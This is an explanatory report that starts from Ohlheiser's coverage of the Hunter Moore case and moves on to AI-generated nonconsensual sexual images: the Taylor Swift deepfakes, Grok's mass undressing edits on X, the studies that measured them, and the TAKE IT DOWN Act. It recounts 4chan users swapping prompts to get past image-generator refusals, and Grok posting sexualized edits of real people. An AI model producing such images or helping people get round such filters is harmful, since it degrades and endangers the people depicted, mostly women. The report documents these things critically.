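# A. W. Ohlheiser's reporting on online harassment and AI-generated sexual images

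## Ohlheiser's early reporting on harassment and nonconsensual images

A. W. Ohlheiser, whose earlier work carries the byline Abby Ohlheiser, is a journalist who covers internet culture and the harm people do to one another online. In December 2015 they reported for the Washington Post on the sentencing of Hunter Moore, a Californian who had run a website of nude photographs, many published without the subjects' consent. The article came out years before ordinary people could use AI to turn a snapshot into a fake nude. As in Moore's case, prosecutors still have to search for a crime that fits when an intimate picture is posted online against someone's will.

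Ohlheiser later worked at MIT Technology Review, whose staff page, *Our mission*, lists Abby Ohlheiser as senior editor for digital culture. The page has no date, but it is almost certainly from 2020 or later because it also lists people working on a "Pandemic Technology Project".

In 2015, newspapers and prosecutors called Moore's business "revenge porn," the popular name for publishing real intimate images of someone without their consent. "Nonconsensual intimate imagery" is a broader term for nude or sexual images of a person, real or synthetic, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. It fits the Moore case better than the older term because it applies regardless of motive, and some of Moore's images came from a hacker working for money.

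The synthetic images are mostly deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to do or say something they did not. Many are now made with generative AI, which learns from large collections of data to produce new text, images, audio or video. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *What Is Deepfake Porn and Why Is It Thriving*, Sophie Maddocks, a doctoral candidate who studies image-based sexual abuse, described algorithms that remove the clothes from a picture and said that anyone can access the technology through apps and websites. *A Weapon Against Women in Politics*, a paper on synthetic sexual images, also covers software that puts a person's face onto existing pornography, and AI that generates a completely new picture of someone in a nude or sexual situation. Making such images used to take specialised skill but now takes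 little more than an internet connection.

None of it figured in the case against Moore, which turned on real photographs and how he got them.

### Hunter Moore and IsAnyoneUp.com

Moore launched IsAnyoneUp.com in 2010 and ran it until April 2012. *Revenge porn purveyor is sentenced to prison*, published in The Herald of Everett, Washington, appears to be a reprint of Ohlheiser's article. It has no byline, but its headline differs from the Post's only in leaving out Moore's name. According to the article, angry former partners uploaded nude or compromising photographs, and Moore posted them publicly, often with the subject's name, social media accounts and contact information.

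Those details did much of the harm because they identified people who might otherwise have gone unrecognised and gave strangers a way to contact and taunt them. Moore said the site drew about 30 million page views a month and earned up to $13,000 a month from advertising. He refused requests to take pictures down and said repeatedly that the law protected him.

Moore was more open in court. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Operator of ‘Revenge Porn’ Website Sentenced to 2½ Years in Federal Prison*, he admitted that people had submitted pictures for revenge and without the victims' permission. He also admitted that he had told a man named Charles Evens to break into Google email accounts to get more photographs.

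The plea agreement describes one such transaction from late 2011. Moore emailed Evens that he would like as many nude pictures from hacked accounts as possible. Evens broke into a victim's account, took pictures and sent them to Moore, who paid him $145.70 through PayPal. One of the pictures appeared on the site on December 29. In a separate release on Evens, the U.S. Department of Justice reported that he had admitted hacking into accounts belonging to hundreds of victims. Someone could become a victim this way without ever having shared a photograph with a partner, because having one in an email account was enough.

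The FBI investigated, and both men were under arrest by the end of January 2014. On December 2, 2015, federal judge Dolly Gee in Los Angeles sentenced Moore to two and a half years in prison, three years of supervised release and a $2,000 fine. She also ordered a mental health evaluation in prison and told him his poor judgment had caused his victims and family much pain.

The Justice Department's release on Moore agrees with the report about the prison term, the fine and the two charges, and adds that Gee called the conduct "particularly reprehensible". It does not mention supervised release, but *Revenge porn 'king' Hunter Moore sent down for 2.5 years, fined $2k* (2015), from the British technology site The Register, separately confirms it. The article also reports the conditions, which required Moore to declare all his email accounts, screen names, passwords and internet providers to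 the court. He had faced up to seven years in prison and a $500,000 fine, and The Register wrote that he "got off light".

### A sentence for hacking

Moore pleaded guilty in February 2015 to one count each of unauthorized access to a protected computer to obtain information for private financial gain and aggravated identity theft. According to The Herald's text, these charges had "little to do with the core problems of revenge porn itself".

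In American federal law, a "protected computer" is practically any computer with an internet connection, and aggravated identity theft means, roughly, using another person's identifying information while committing certain other felonies. Both offences concern what Evens and Moore did to the email accounts, so a woman whose ex-boyfriend had sent her picture to the site was not a victim of either unless her account had also been hacked.

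Evens pleaded guilty to the same two counts as Moore, and Gee sentenced him to 25 months, with one month for hacking and a mandatory 24 for identity theft. She also ordered him to pay $147.50 in restitution to one of the hacking victims. Moore faced the same two-year mandatory minimum. If Gee divided his 30-month sentence the same way, 24 months were for identity theft, six were for hacking, and none were for running the site. Neither count was for publishing the pictures, but Gee could consider their publication when she chose the length of the term, and her remarks about the victims' pain suggest that she had it in mind.

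The plea deal to which the report attributes the sentence made the case much smaller, but apparently the original indictment never included a charge for publishing the photographs. Courthouse News summarized its 15 counts as conspiracy, aggravated identity theft and computer crimes.

The hacking charges may have fitted better than the report allows. Charlotte Laws, whose daughter's photograph appeared on the site, spent two years gathering evidence from more than 40 victims and gave it to the FBI. She estimated that only about 36% of the unedited photographs had come from exes, and some of the women had reason to think that a hacker had got into the ex's account. The percentage is rough, because Laws was a campaigner and her sample wasn't random. Some people also submitted their own pictures, so not all the rest were stolen. Still, if her estimate was anywhere near right, "angry exes" is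 too simple an account of the site's sources, and theft mattered more to the business than the name "revenge porn" implies. The charges would then have covered much of the harm, but not the harm to people whose former partners uploaded the pictures themselves.

The court record can't settle that question. A report on a sentencing is strong evidence of what the defendant admitted and what the judge imposed, and on both points the Moore report closely matches the government's account. Such a report is much weaker evidence on anything the court didn't need to decide. The Moore report quotes the judge but none of the victims. It has no figure for how many people appeared on the site and no information about where their photographs went after it closed, which may have mattered more to many of them than the length of Moore's prison term.

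Moore's case is also not a reliable guide to how prosecutors treated other people who ran such sites. He was unusually exposed to prosecution because he had paid a hacker, leaving emails and a PayPal payment as evidence. Federal prosecutors would have had a much weaker case against someone who posted only what strangers sent in, and there might never have been a court case for a reporter to cover.

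### Revenge porn law in 2015

California made revenge porn a crime in October 2013. Prosecutors could not use the law against Moore, whose site had closed 18 months earlier, because the US Constitution bars retroactive criminal laws.

The report mentions one case where the law did arrive in time. In December 2014, prosecutors won their first conviction under it, against Noe Iniguez, who had posted a nude photograph of his ex on her employer's Facebook page. He got a year in jail. The contrast with Moore looks odd, because Moore published such pictures as a business but got his longer sentence for breaking into email.

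The Iniguez case also shows that this kind of harassment never needed a dedicated website. He chose a page on an ordinary social network where his ex's employer would see the photograph, so closing IsAnyoneUp.com would not have helped her.

At least 26 states had revenge porn laws by December 2015, according to a count cited in the report from the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an advocacy group that works against this kind of abuse. As many as 24 states may have had none, so whether publishing an ex's intimate photograph was a crime depended on the state. That count is now long out of date. Federal law has changed too. A gap in it had left prosecutors to pursue Moore through his hacker, but the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes publishing nonconsensual intimate digital content illegal, according to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026).

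### Other articles under the Ohlheiser byline

The Moore report is the only article on nonconsensual images that can be confidently attributed to Ohlheiser, though Ohlheiser may well have written others. The Benton Institute's *Abby Ohlheiser*, an author page at a nonprofit that follows communications policy, summarizes five other pieces, none about harassment, without naming the outlets that published them. Four deal with how technology companies decide what people see, which also matters to anyone trying to get a picture taken down.

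One of them followed the police shooting of Philando Castile in Minnesota in July 2016. Diamond Reynolds, who was in the passenger seat, broadcast the aftermath on Facebook Live while Castile lay dying. Her video disappeared from Facebook that night and later returned with a warning about graphic imagery. The company blamed a "technical glitch" and explained no further. Ohlheiser wrote that people had long used live streaming to hold the powerful to account, and questioned whether Facebook was ready to judge which raw moments should stay up. Reynolds needed her video left up and Moore's victims needed their pictures taken down, but they all depended on the decisions of whoever ran the site.

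Another article covered Google's search suggestions. When someone typed "Russia collusion", the first word Google suggested adding was "delusion". Francesca Tripodi, a sociologist at James Madison University, had set out to document how a search that feels like neutral research can lead people to material made for them, and she saw the suggestion as a sign of this. Results for "collusion delusion" were aimed at conservatives, who were also the people most likely to search for the phrase.

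Ohlheiser also wrote about Facebook's Trending bar, a list of news topics shown to users. Facebook had faced accusations that human bias shaped the list, and responded by giving an algorithm more of the work. A newsletter that tracked the results recorded 31 articles each from Yahoo and USA Today, more than from any other publication, although both trailed in overall engagement over the same period. In its first weeks, the new version promoted conspiracy theories, old news and fake stories, including one from a site with "Fakingnews" in its domain name. It was generally slow to pick up major developing news, except for Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie's divorce.

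## Ohlheiser's reporting on generative AI and the people it harms

Ohlheiser's articles on Google and Facebook dealt with software that chooses what people see. Their explainer *AI automated discrimination. Here's how to spot it*, produced with the news site Capital B and published by Vox in June 2023, covers software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or parole. No article by Ohlheiser from 2023 to 2026 on deepfakes, synthetic sexual images or AI-assisted harassment has been found, though some may exist.

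The explainer covers AI bias, an unfair pattern in an AI system's results that disadvantages some groups of people. Unlike the abuse in the Moore case, it can occur without anyone intending it. Ohlheiser begins by explaining that AI learns by finding patterns. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI startup Hugging Face, told Ohlheiser that AI systems "will home in on the dominant patterns, whatever they are." Bias can come from the training data, the task or the algorithm (the instructions the software follows). For example, a face recognition system that learns mostly from photographs of white people may work badly on everyone else.

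Policing data can mislead even when it looks like a plain record of events. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a program that helps decide whether to detain someone after an arrest. Its data includes false convictions and leaves out people who commit crimes without getting caught. If two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime but police patrol one far more heavily, they will make more arrests there, and the program may then rate its residents as more dangerous.

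*Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et decisions algorithmiques* (2025), the French version of a report for the Council of Europe, gives a more detailed list of five ways an AI system can discriminate by accident, taken from the scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst. All five could happen in a program that ranks job applicants. First, the employer has to decide what the program should look for, and if a "good" employee is one who has never taken long leave, many mothers will rank low. Second, the program learns from the records of past employees whom managers have labelled good or bad, so it picks up any prejudice in the labels. Third, if most of those records are men's, the program has little data for assessing women. Fourth, the employer chooses which details the program considers, and may leave out details that would show what some applicants can do. Fifth, a detail that looks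 neutral can stand in for a protected one. Ohlheiser's explainer gives the example of an employer who hides applicants' gender from a program whose training data favours men. The program may still learn to tell male-sounding names from female-sounding ones, or to mark down a degree from an all-women's college.

A rejected applicant may never find out about any of this. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) points out that people often judge whether an employer is fair by comparison, for instance by seeing which colleagues get promoted. An applicant whom a program turns down usually sees only their own result, which makes it harder to bring a claim under EU law, because a claim depends on some initial sign of discrimination. Discrimination may show up only when someone compares the results for many applicants, and applicants rarely have those results.

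Conitzer proposed auditing AI systems and making them more transparent, particularly those involved in important decisions. Many were proprietary, so outsiders couldn't check them. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expected the models to help reduce bias. He said developers could now tell a model they wanted it to be unbiased, and that it was "pretty good at that". Ohlheiser objected that this meant trusting the technology to fix itself, with its creators in charge. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, wanted regulation and thought companies wouldn't regulate themselves without outside pressure.

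Luccioni questioned whether AI should be used for some tasks at all. Her example was medical paperwork, where ChatGPT might write down the wrong prescription and a patient might die. She also said no system existed for holding anyone accountable for such mistakes.

Interviews like these can explain how bias gets into a system and where experts disagree about it, but they can't establish how often a particular hiring program unfairly rejects women or whether an audit would fix the problem. The explainer doesn't test any of the remedies. Altman's would be fairly easy to test by giving a model pairs of applications that differ only in the name, with and without an instruction to be fair, and comparing the results.

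Some people also use AI to discriminate on purpose, which the Council of Europe report adds as a sixth route. An employer might choose certain details because they screen out women. The women would find this as hard to detect as accidental discrimination.

Harassment with AI-made sexual images is also deliberate, but it is usually much more obvious to the victim once she finds the images. The technology news site 404 Media reported on a woman named Chew, whose harasser, Ron, posted degrading content about her all over the internet. He also contacted her directly, sometimes insulting her and sometimes begging for forgiveness. Nearly a year later she was still dealing with the consequences, and she said that at times the images had made her "not want to be around any more". Her account is good evidence of how the campaign affected her, though one case can't show how common such campaigns are.

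Removing bias from the software would not have protected Chew, because Ron was using it to make the images he wanted. She needed someone to stop him and get the images taken down. Stopping one person would probably do less for a celebrity because, according to 404 Media, famous women are often the targets of groups of "fans" who trade prompts and tools for making the images.

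## What the Taylor Swift and Grok incidents showed

Such a group targeted the singer Taylor Swift in January 2024, when fake sexual images of her spread across X (formerly Twitter). Two years later, people on X were using Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, to make sexualized pictures of politicians, influencers and strangers. The evidence on both incidents comes from reporters and researchers other than Ohlheiser.

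### The Taylor Swift images

The explicit AI images of Taylor Swift probably began as a game on 4chan, an anonymous message board. According to The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024), the research firm Graphika traced them to a thread where users challenged one another to get lewd pictures of famous women out of image generators designed to refuse. Users praised good results and asked for the prompts behind them. Graphika found that the first explicit AI image of Swift appeared in the thread on January 6, and that the images reached the messaging app Telegram 11 days later and X the day after that. Many other actresses, singers and politicians appeared on the board more often than Swift.

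The images of Swift went viral on X on Wednesday, January 24. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* quotes reporting from 404 Media and The Verge. 404 Media found the same pictures in a Telegram group devoted to abusive images of women, where members had posted them a day earlier, and reported that the group used a free Microsoft image generator. The Verge reported that one post from a verified user drew more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts. It stayed up for about 17 hours before X suspended the account.

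Other outlets reported different view counts. ABC News' *Pornographic deepfakes of Taylor Swift emerged on social media* cites The New York Times for a figure of 47 million views for one image, while NBC New York's *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* gives 27 million views in 19 hours. Reporters may have checked the counter at different times or looked at different posts. These figures don't measure how many people saw the images, because X can count the same person more than once.

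Swift's fans acted without waiting for X, reporting accounts en masse and flooding the hashtags with real pictures of her performing, as described in SBS's *Explicit AI-generated images of Taylor Swift on social media*. Some fans said the mass reporting got the images taken down, though it's hard to tell how much it contributed.

By Sunday, X had blocked searches for Swift's name. Joe Benarroch, X's head of business operations, called this "a temporary action" in Reuters' *Taylor Swift searches blocked on X after fake explicit images spread* (2024). The block hid ordinary posts about Swift as well as the fakes, and users easily got round it. Searches worked normally again by Tuesday, according to the Associated Press's *X restores Taylor Swift searches after deepfake explicit images triggered temporary block* (2024).

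Microsoft added protections to Designer, its image generator. Columbia Journalism Review's *Taylor Swift deepfakes could be the tip of an AI-generated iceberg* (2024) points out that the Telegram group went on sharing pictures made with other tools.

Few targets have fans who will do this for them. Caryn Marjorie, a social media influencer, told the journalist Brian Contreras that she "didn't get the same treatment as Taylor Swift" and that an account posting explicit deepfakes of her stayed online even though she had reported it repeatedly.

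### How Grok edited other people's photographs

The 4chan users had to get around a filter, but a nudify tool has no such filter because it is designed to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexualized image. Most of these apps use a model trained to predict what the person would look like naked, according to *A Weapon Against Women in Politics*. One study of 20 such apps found that 19 specialized in undressing women.

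These tools already had a large market. AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* cites the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, which estimated that they had 483 million downloads and more than $122 million in revenue. The tools can work from a single photograph, whereas in the early days of face-swapping a fake of Swift required thousands of pictures of her face, powerful hardware and a lot of patience, according to 404 Media's *The Taylor Swift Deepfakes Disaster Threatens to Change the Internet*.

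Grok brought the same ability to X, a major social network where it has its own account. Without using any trick, a user could reply to someone's photograph, tag Grok and ask it to put the person in a bikini. Grok then posted the edited picture in the same public thread, where the person in it and everyone else could see it. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics, reports that 95% of the posts tagging Grok in its sample were replies to other people's posts, and that 83% of the people making requests appeared to be men.

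Users had asked Grok for such images before. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a paper on the technology behind them, lists a May 2025 article from 404 Media about Grok undressing women in public on X. The requests increased through December, and X added an image-editing feature late that month. On December 31, Elon Musk, who owns X and Grok's developer xAI, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) in The New York Times.

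X restricted Grok's image generation in two steps. On January 8 or 9 it limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying users, which reduced the number of images but still let those users make them. About a week later it said that nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics found that by January 13–14, the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to under 10%, so the safeguards had a real effect on X. But Grok still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and the new rules didn't cover Grok's separate app and website.

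That gap remained in June 2026, when WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and one American politician still accessible on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Harrison Dupré's *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026) reported that in November, Oregon and Virginia sued over Grok's images.

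### How many images Grok made

Three groups measured what Grok was posting on X, and they counted different things. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, reported the highest total.

| Who measured | Period | Images examined | What they counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | Dec 31 – Jan 8 | 525,000, from Jan 1–7 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
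| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Dec 29 – Jan 8 | Random sample of 20,000 | Sexualized images of women, men or children | 65% | 3 million of 4.6 million |
| AI Forensics | Dec 25 – Jan 1 | 20,000, with no filter for content | People in minimal attire | 53% | None |

For the Times estimate, Conger and colleagues got the number of images from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. One AI model picked out the images showing women, another judged whether they were "sexual in nature", and the reporters checked a selection by hand. They then applied the resulting share to all nine days, although the images they examined came from only seven.

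The Center used a broader definition, counting an image as sexualized if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or with fluid on them that was meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the Center's results, which classed 12,995 of the 20,000 images as sexualized, including 101 that appeared to show children. Scaled up to about 4.6 million images, those counts give roughly three million sexualized images, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children.

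The two extra days explain little of the gap, since 65%, the Center's figure, of the Times's 4.4 million images would still be almost 2.9 million. Leaving out men explains more of it. In the AI Forensics sample, women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire, so around 43% of the images showed women dressed that way, close to the Times's 41%. If women made up the same proportion of the Center's sexualized images, its 65% would fall to about 53%. The rest of the difference probably comes from the Center's broad definition, which includes swimwear, and the Times's deliberately conservative estimate.

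A fourth count, by the researcher Genevieve Oh, is consistent with these figures. Oh found more than 7,700 sexualized images an hour on January 7, according to Tenbarge's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs*. The Times total works out to about 8,300 an hour and the Center's to about 11,400, so the scale is not seriously in doubt. For images of women alone, 1.8 million is the safer number.

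The figure for children is less certain because it rests on 101 images. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, not counting any mistakes about age. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found a higher share, 2%, of people who appeared to be 18 or younger, but it included children who were not in minimal attire. It also relied on Google's Gemini model to judge age.

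None of these totals measures the number of victims. An AFP story carried by SpaceDaily noted that the Center did not say how many of the images were made without the subject's consent. Musk's bikini picture would have met the Center's definition. One woman could also be the subject of hundreds of images.

### Who the targets were

Celebrities got most of the attention, but only 6% of the Grok images that AI Forensics collected showed public figures. Those images showed more than 350 people, about a third of them politicians. The other 94% can't all have shown private individuals, since some presumably showed invented people or no people at all.

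More direct evidence comes from 4chan. For *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), Cui, Wu and Zhang collected 41 days of posts, starting in late January 2026, from a board where users ask others to make sexual images. They identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos, 55.8% of which showed people who were not celebrities. They counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity, so the non-celebrities were mostly people with little or no public profile.

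Earlier studies had put the share of non-celebrities at 4.7%. The change is probably smaller than it looks, because MrDeepFakes, a site that featured heavily in the earlier research, allowed only celebrity targets. The software that sorted the 4chan images also classified only 88 of 100 images correctly in a test. Still, requests for non-celebrities outnumbered requests for celebrities by nearly three to one, which suggests many users wanted pictures of people they knew.

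A fix like Microsoft's could not have stopped most of this production. Cui and colleagues attributed about two-thirds of the videos to Wan and more than 40% of the images to the Stable Diffusion family. Both are open models that people can run on their own computers, without a company checking the request. However, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, found that users' skills varied by site, with technically skilled people gathering on sites such as 4chan and less skilled users more active on Reddit.

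Surveys can reach people whose pictures never appear on a public board. In one survey of more than 16,000 people in 10 countries, 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without consent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The true figure may be higher, since people can only report images they know about.

The best evidence on women in politics is a collection of cases in *A Weapon Against Women in Politics*, which examines 100 incidents in 14 countries between 2017 and 2025 in which someone made fake intimate images of a public official. At least 21 involved older editing methods such as Photoshop rather than AI. At least 42 came at a critical political moment, such as a campaign. Only three of the targets were men. The cases came from English-language reports, so they can't show how common the abuse is or which countries have the most of it, but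 gaps in the reporting are unlikely to explain such a large imbalance between women and men.

Some users had Grok add or remove women's religious or cultural clothing in images. Tenbarge reviewed 500 Grok images from January 6 to 9 for WIRED and found such edits in about 5% of them, most commonly involving saris and modest Islamic clothing. That is only about 25 images, so the percentage is rough. An account with over 180,000 followers had Grok remove three women's hijabs and put the women in revealing dresses, and the resulting image drew more than 700,000 views.

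The Center could have left pictures edited to remove a woman's hijab out of its count of three million, since they may not be sexual by the definition it used. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor and president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, told Tenbarge that removing a hijab was "much worse in some ways, because it's subtle." A woman who covers her hair in public may feel as exposed by an edit that shows it as another woman would by one that puts her in a bikini.

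The evidence on sex workers is almost entirely testimony. AlgorithmWatch drew on 25 victims' accounts, including interviews with several sex workers, which show what can happen but not how often. All the sex workers it interviewed had lost income because they became afraid to advertise. Annie, a non-binary sex worker from Poland, said an ex-girlfriend had sent fake nudes to Annie's family and revealed Annie's work. The pictures then spread online, and details in the original photographs showed where Annie lived, so Annie had to move. Asking a platform for help can also be dangerous, because many ask for identifying information before they will take anything down.

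Laura, a sex worker in the UK, found a fake picture of herself kissing someone famous. Police told her they could do little because AI had generated it. She also got little sympathy from people who thought she should have expected it, given what she posted. Julie, a journalist in Rio de Janeiro, heard much the same from her friends after more than 20 accounts attacked her with images made with Grok.

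### Private images and lasting effects

Every count of Grok's images on X leaves out what people made in private. AI Forensics found that the overwhelming majority of the content in 2,000 conversations with Grok showed nudity or sexual activity, and that it was far more explicit than what Grok posted publicly. Without xAI's records, it is hard to say whether those conversations were typical. Outsiders have trouble studying even public material. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into AI-made sexual images on the site.

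Some of the abuse happens between people who know each other and may never appear on a public site. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes abusers using sexual deepfakes against their partners, and students using nudify apps on classmates, most of them female. In Australia, a man made sexual deepfakes of at least 16 colleagues in the civil service and kept them on his phone, where no search of public posts would have found them.

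Counts of images also don't show how long the harm lasts. *Traces of Abuse* (2026), a paper on how investigators handle image-based sexual abuse, lists anxiety, stress and depression among its effects, which can make it hard for victims to get through ordinary days. That research covers both real and synthetic images. Kylie Brewer, whose story appears in 404 Media's *The Most Dejected I've Ever Felt* (2026), learned from strangers' messages that someone had set up an OnlyFans account in her name using Grok-made nudes. A count of Grok's output would include those pictures but not record that someone was using them to impersonate her.

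A fake can do this kind of damage without fooling anyone. Several of the pictures in *A Weapon Against Women in Politics* were obviously crude, but they still humiliated the women in them. Cara Hunter, a politician in Northern Ireland, was weeks from an election in 2022 when a deepfake video of her began to circulate. She had to decide whether to deny it at once or wait until after the vote. Sabrina Javellana, a city commissioner in Florida, made her social media accounts private, changed how she dressed in public and stopped walking alone at night. She decided not to run for re-election, though she was confident that she could win.

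## What laws and platform rules now do

Until May 2025, publishing a fake nude of someone like Javellana was not in itself a federal crime in the United States. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* made it one, along with publishing real intimate images without consent. The criminal provisions took effect when the president signed the Act on May 19, 2025. The Act also requires platforms to remove such images on request, and gave them a year to prepare.

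### What prosecutors must prove

The Act defines a sexual deepfake, which it terms a "digital forgery", as an intimate image of an identifiable person that someone made or altered with software and that a reasonable person couldn't tell from a real one. It uses a 2022 law's definition of "intimate", which roughly covers exposed genitals, anuses and female nipples, sexual fluids, and sexually explicit conduct.

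Much of what people made with Grok falls outside that definition. A picture of a woman in a bikini or with her hijab removed usually doesn't qualify, however degrading it is. Many of the sexualized images in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate were therefore probably legal to publish under the Act, as are fakes too crude to pass for real.

For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published it online without the consent of the person depicted. They must also prove that the person hadn't voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting, and that it isn't a matter of public concern. Finally, they must prove that the defendant either intended or caused psychological, financial or reputational harm to the person, so a defendant who says he posted the image as a joke can still be guilty if it hurt her.

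The rules for real images are nearly the same as those for fakes. Instead of proving lack of consent, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew or should have known that the person pictured expected privacy when someone took or obtained the image. Agreeing to be photographed, or sending the picture to one person, doesn't count as consent to publication. The "commercial setting" condition probably excludes many real pictures that sex workers have sold, but the law seems to cover a fake that shows a sex worker doing something she never did on camera.

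When the victim is a minor, the Act requires prosecutors to prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone. Child sexual abuse material falls under other federal laws. The maximum sentence under the Act is two years for an image of an adult and three for one of a minor. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime. Exceptions include police work, court filings, medical use and good-faith reports of abuse.

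Under the Act, it is not a crime to make a forgery that nobody publishes or threatens to publish. The Australian man who kept deepfakes of his colleagues on his phone would not have broken this law.

### How a removal request works

The removal duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly host what users post, and to sites that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images as part of their business. Email and broadband providers are exempt. X is clearly covered, but Grok's separate website may not be, because people mainly go there to use a chatbot.

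A woman who finds a fake nude of herself on a social network can send the platform a written removal request, or authorize someone to send it for her. The request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement that she believes in good faith that it is nonconsensual. She doesn't have to find out who posted it. If the request is valid, the platform must remove the image as soon as possible, and no later than 48 hours after receiving the request. It must also make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows about. She would probably need to send another request for a new fake made from the same photograph, or for the same image on another site.

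The signature and contact details could put off people, such as sex workers, who have reason to hide their identity. A representative can sign and give their own contact details instead, which may help those who have someone to ask.

A 48-hour deadline for removal would have been an improvement for Caryn Marjorie, who repeatedly reported an account without getting it taken down, but it is slow for an image that goes viral. The most notorious post of the Swift images was up for less than a day. Even if someone had sent a valid request the moment it appeared, X would still have had more than a day left to comply when the post came down.

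The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. It treats a platform's failure to "reasonably comply" as an unfair or deceptive business practice and can pursue nonprofits as well as companies. The Act doesn't give the woman in the example a right to sue the platform herself.

### The first conviction

In April 2026 James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, was convicted under the Act, and prosecutors believe he was the first. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 AI models on his phone. Between December 2024 and June 2025 he harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nudes, and sent one victim's co-workers a fake video of her having sex with her father. He also threatened to circulate explicit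 images of victims unless their mothers sent him nude photographs of themselves or their daughters. He posted more than 700 images to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse, and made some of his material using the faces of boys in his community.

Strahler pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene visual representations of child sexual abuse, and publishing digital forgeries. Only the last charge came from the new Act. Moore was charged with hacking and identity theft, not with publishing the pictures. Today, publishing them could itself be a crime against the women pictured, even without hacking. If a court convicted a publisher like Moore of that crime, it would have to order restitution and make him forfeit the proceeds, including advertising income. His site would also have to answer removal requests, which he used to refuse.

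404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that a judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years. Unless his plea covered several counts of publishing forgeries, at least 12 of those years must come from the other two charges. The charge under the Act also can't cover anything he published before May 19, 2025, and officers arrested him that June. Prosecutors could have sent him to prison for a long time on the other two charges alone.

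The Meigs Independent Press article *Columbus man sentenced to 15 years for cyberstalking, creating AI-generated obscene material* reports that local police charged and released the man in 2025, and that the same victim came back three months later with new messages. This suggests that the earlier arrest may not have stopped him, but the detail may be unreliable because the article contains a stray line of chatbot output.

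A defendant who only published forgeries would be a better test of the Act. In May 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) announced the arrests of two men, from New Jersey and Texas, whom it accused of violating the Act by publishing AI deepfake pornography. Experts told Michigan Public that such cases were becoming harder to prosecute.

### Seizing websites

Authorities can also act against a site before charging anyone. On September 14, 2026, Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg announced that his office had seized the domain names of 12 sites selling celebrity deepfakes under a court order. The office's announcement, *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026), describes sexual images and videos of about 1,200 real people, overwhelmingly women and mostly public figures. The office called it the largest known seizure of its kind.

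*Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* (Lane, 2026) reported that the case began with one woman's complaint after she found images of herself on one of the sites. Prosecutors relied on a state law that makes publishing intimate images a misdemeanor, punishable by up to a year in jail. Bragg, the district attorney, would not say whether charges were coming. He said he wanted to target "the infrastructure of crime", starting with the people who host the content, and acknowledged that many more sites were still running.

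Visitors to the seized domains now see a notice from prosecutors, but a domain name is only a site's address, so the files may still exist. Bradbury (2026), in *12 celebrity deepfake websites seized by Manhattan DA*, warns that operators can move quickly to other infrastructure. Bragg's office says it will watch for the same sites under new names.

Federal authorities had taken down two similar domains in June, including CFAKE.com, which the U.S. Department of Justice said it had seized in an international operation. According to Bradbury, the two sites hosted hundreds of thousands of forged images and videos.

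By the end of September 2026, officials had announced at least one conviction, two arrests and 14 seized domains. These figures are good evidence that prosecutors can now charge people for publishing forgeries and that courts will let them seize websites. They don't show whether abuse has declined, because the number of cases also depends on how many victims come forward and how many investigators are assigned. A large site may also close for reasons unrelated to the law. MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025, the month the Act became law, but its operators blamed a loss of data.

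Cui and colleagues made their count on 4chan before platforms had to comply with the 48-hour rule. Repeating it now would be more informative. A much lower number would be encouraging, though users might have moved to other sites or to private chats.

### A right to sue

Criminal cases depend on a prosecutor deciding to pursue them. The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, which is still a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let a person depicted in a sexual deepfake sue in federal court. A 2022 law already lets people sue over real intimate images disclosed without their consent.

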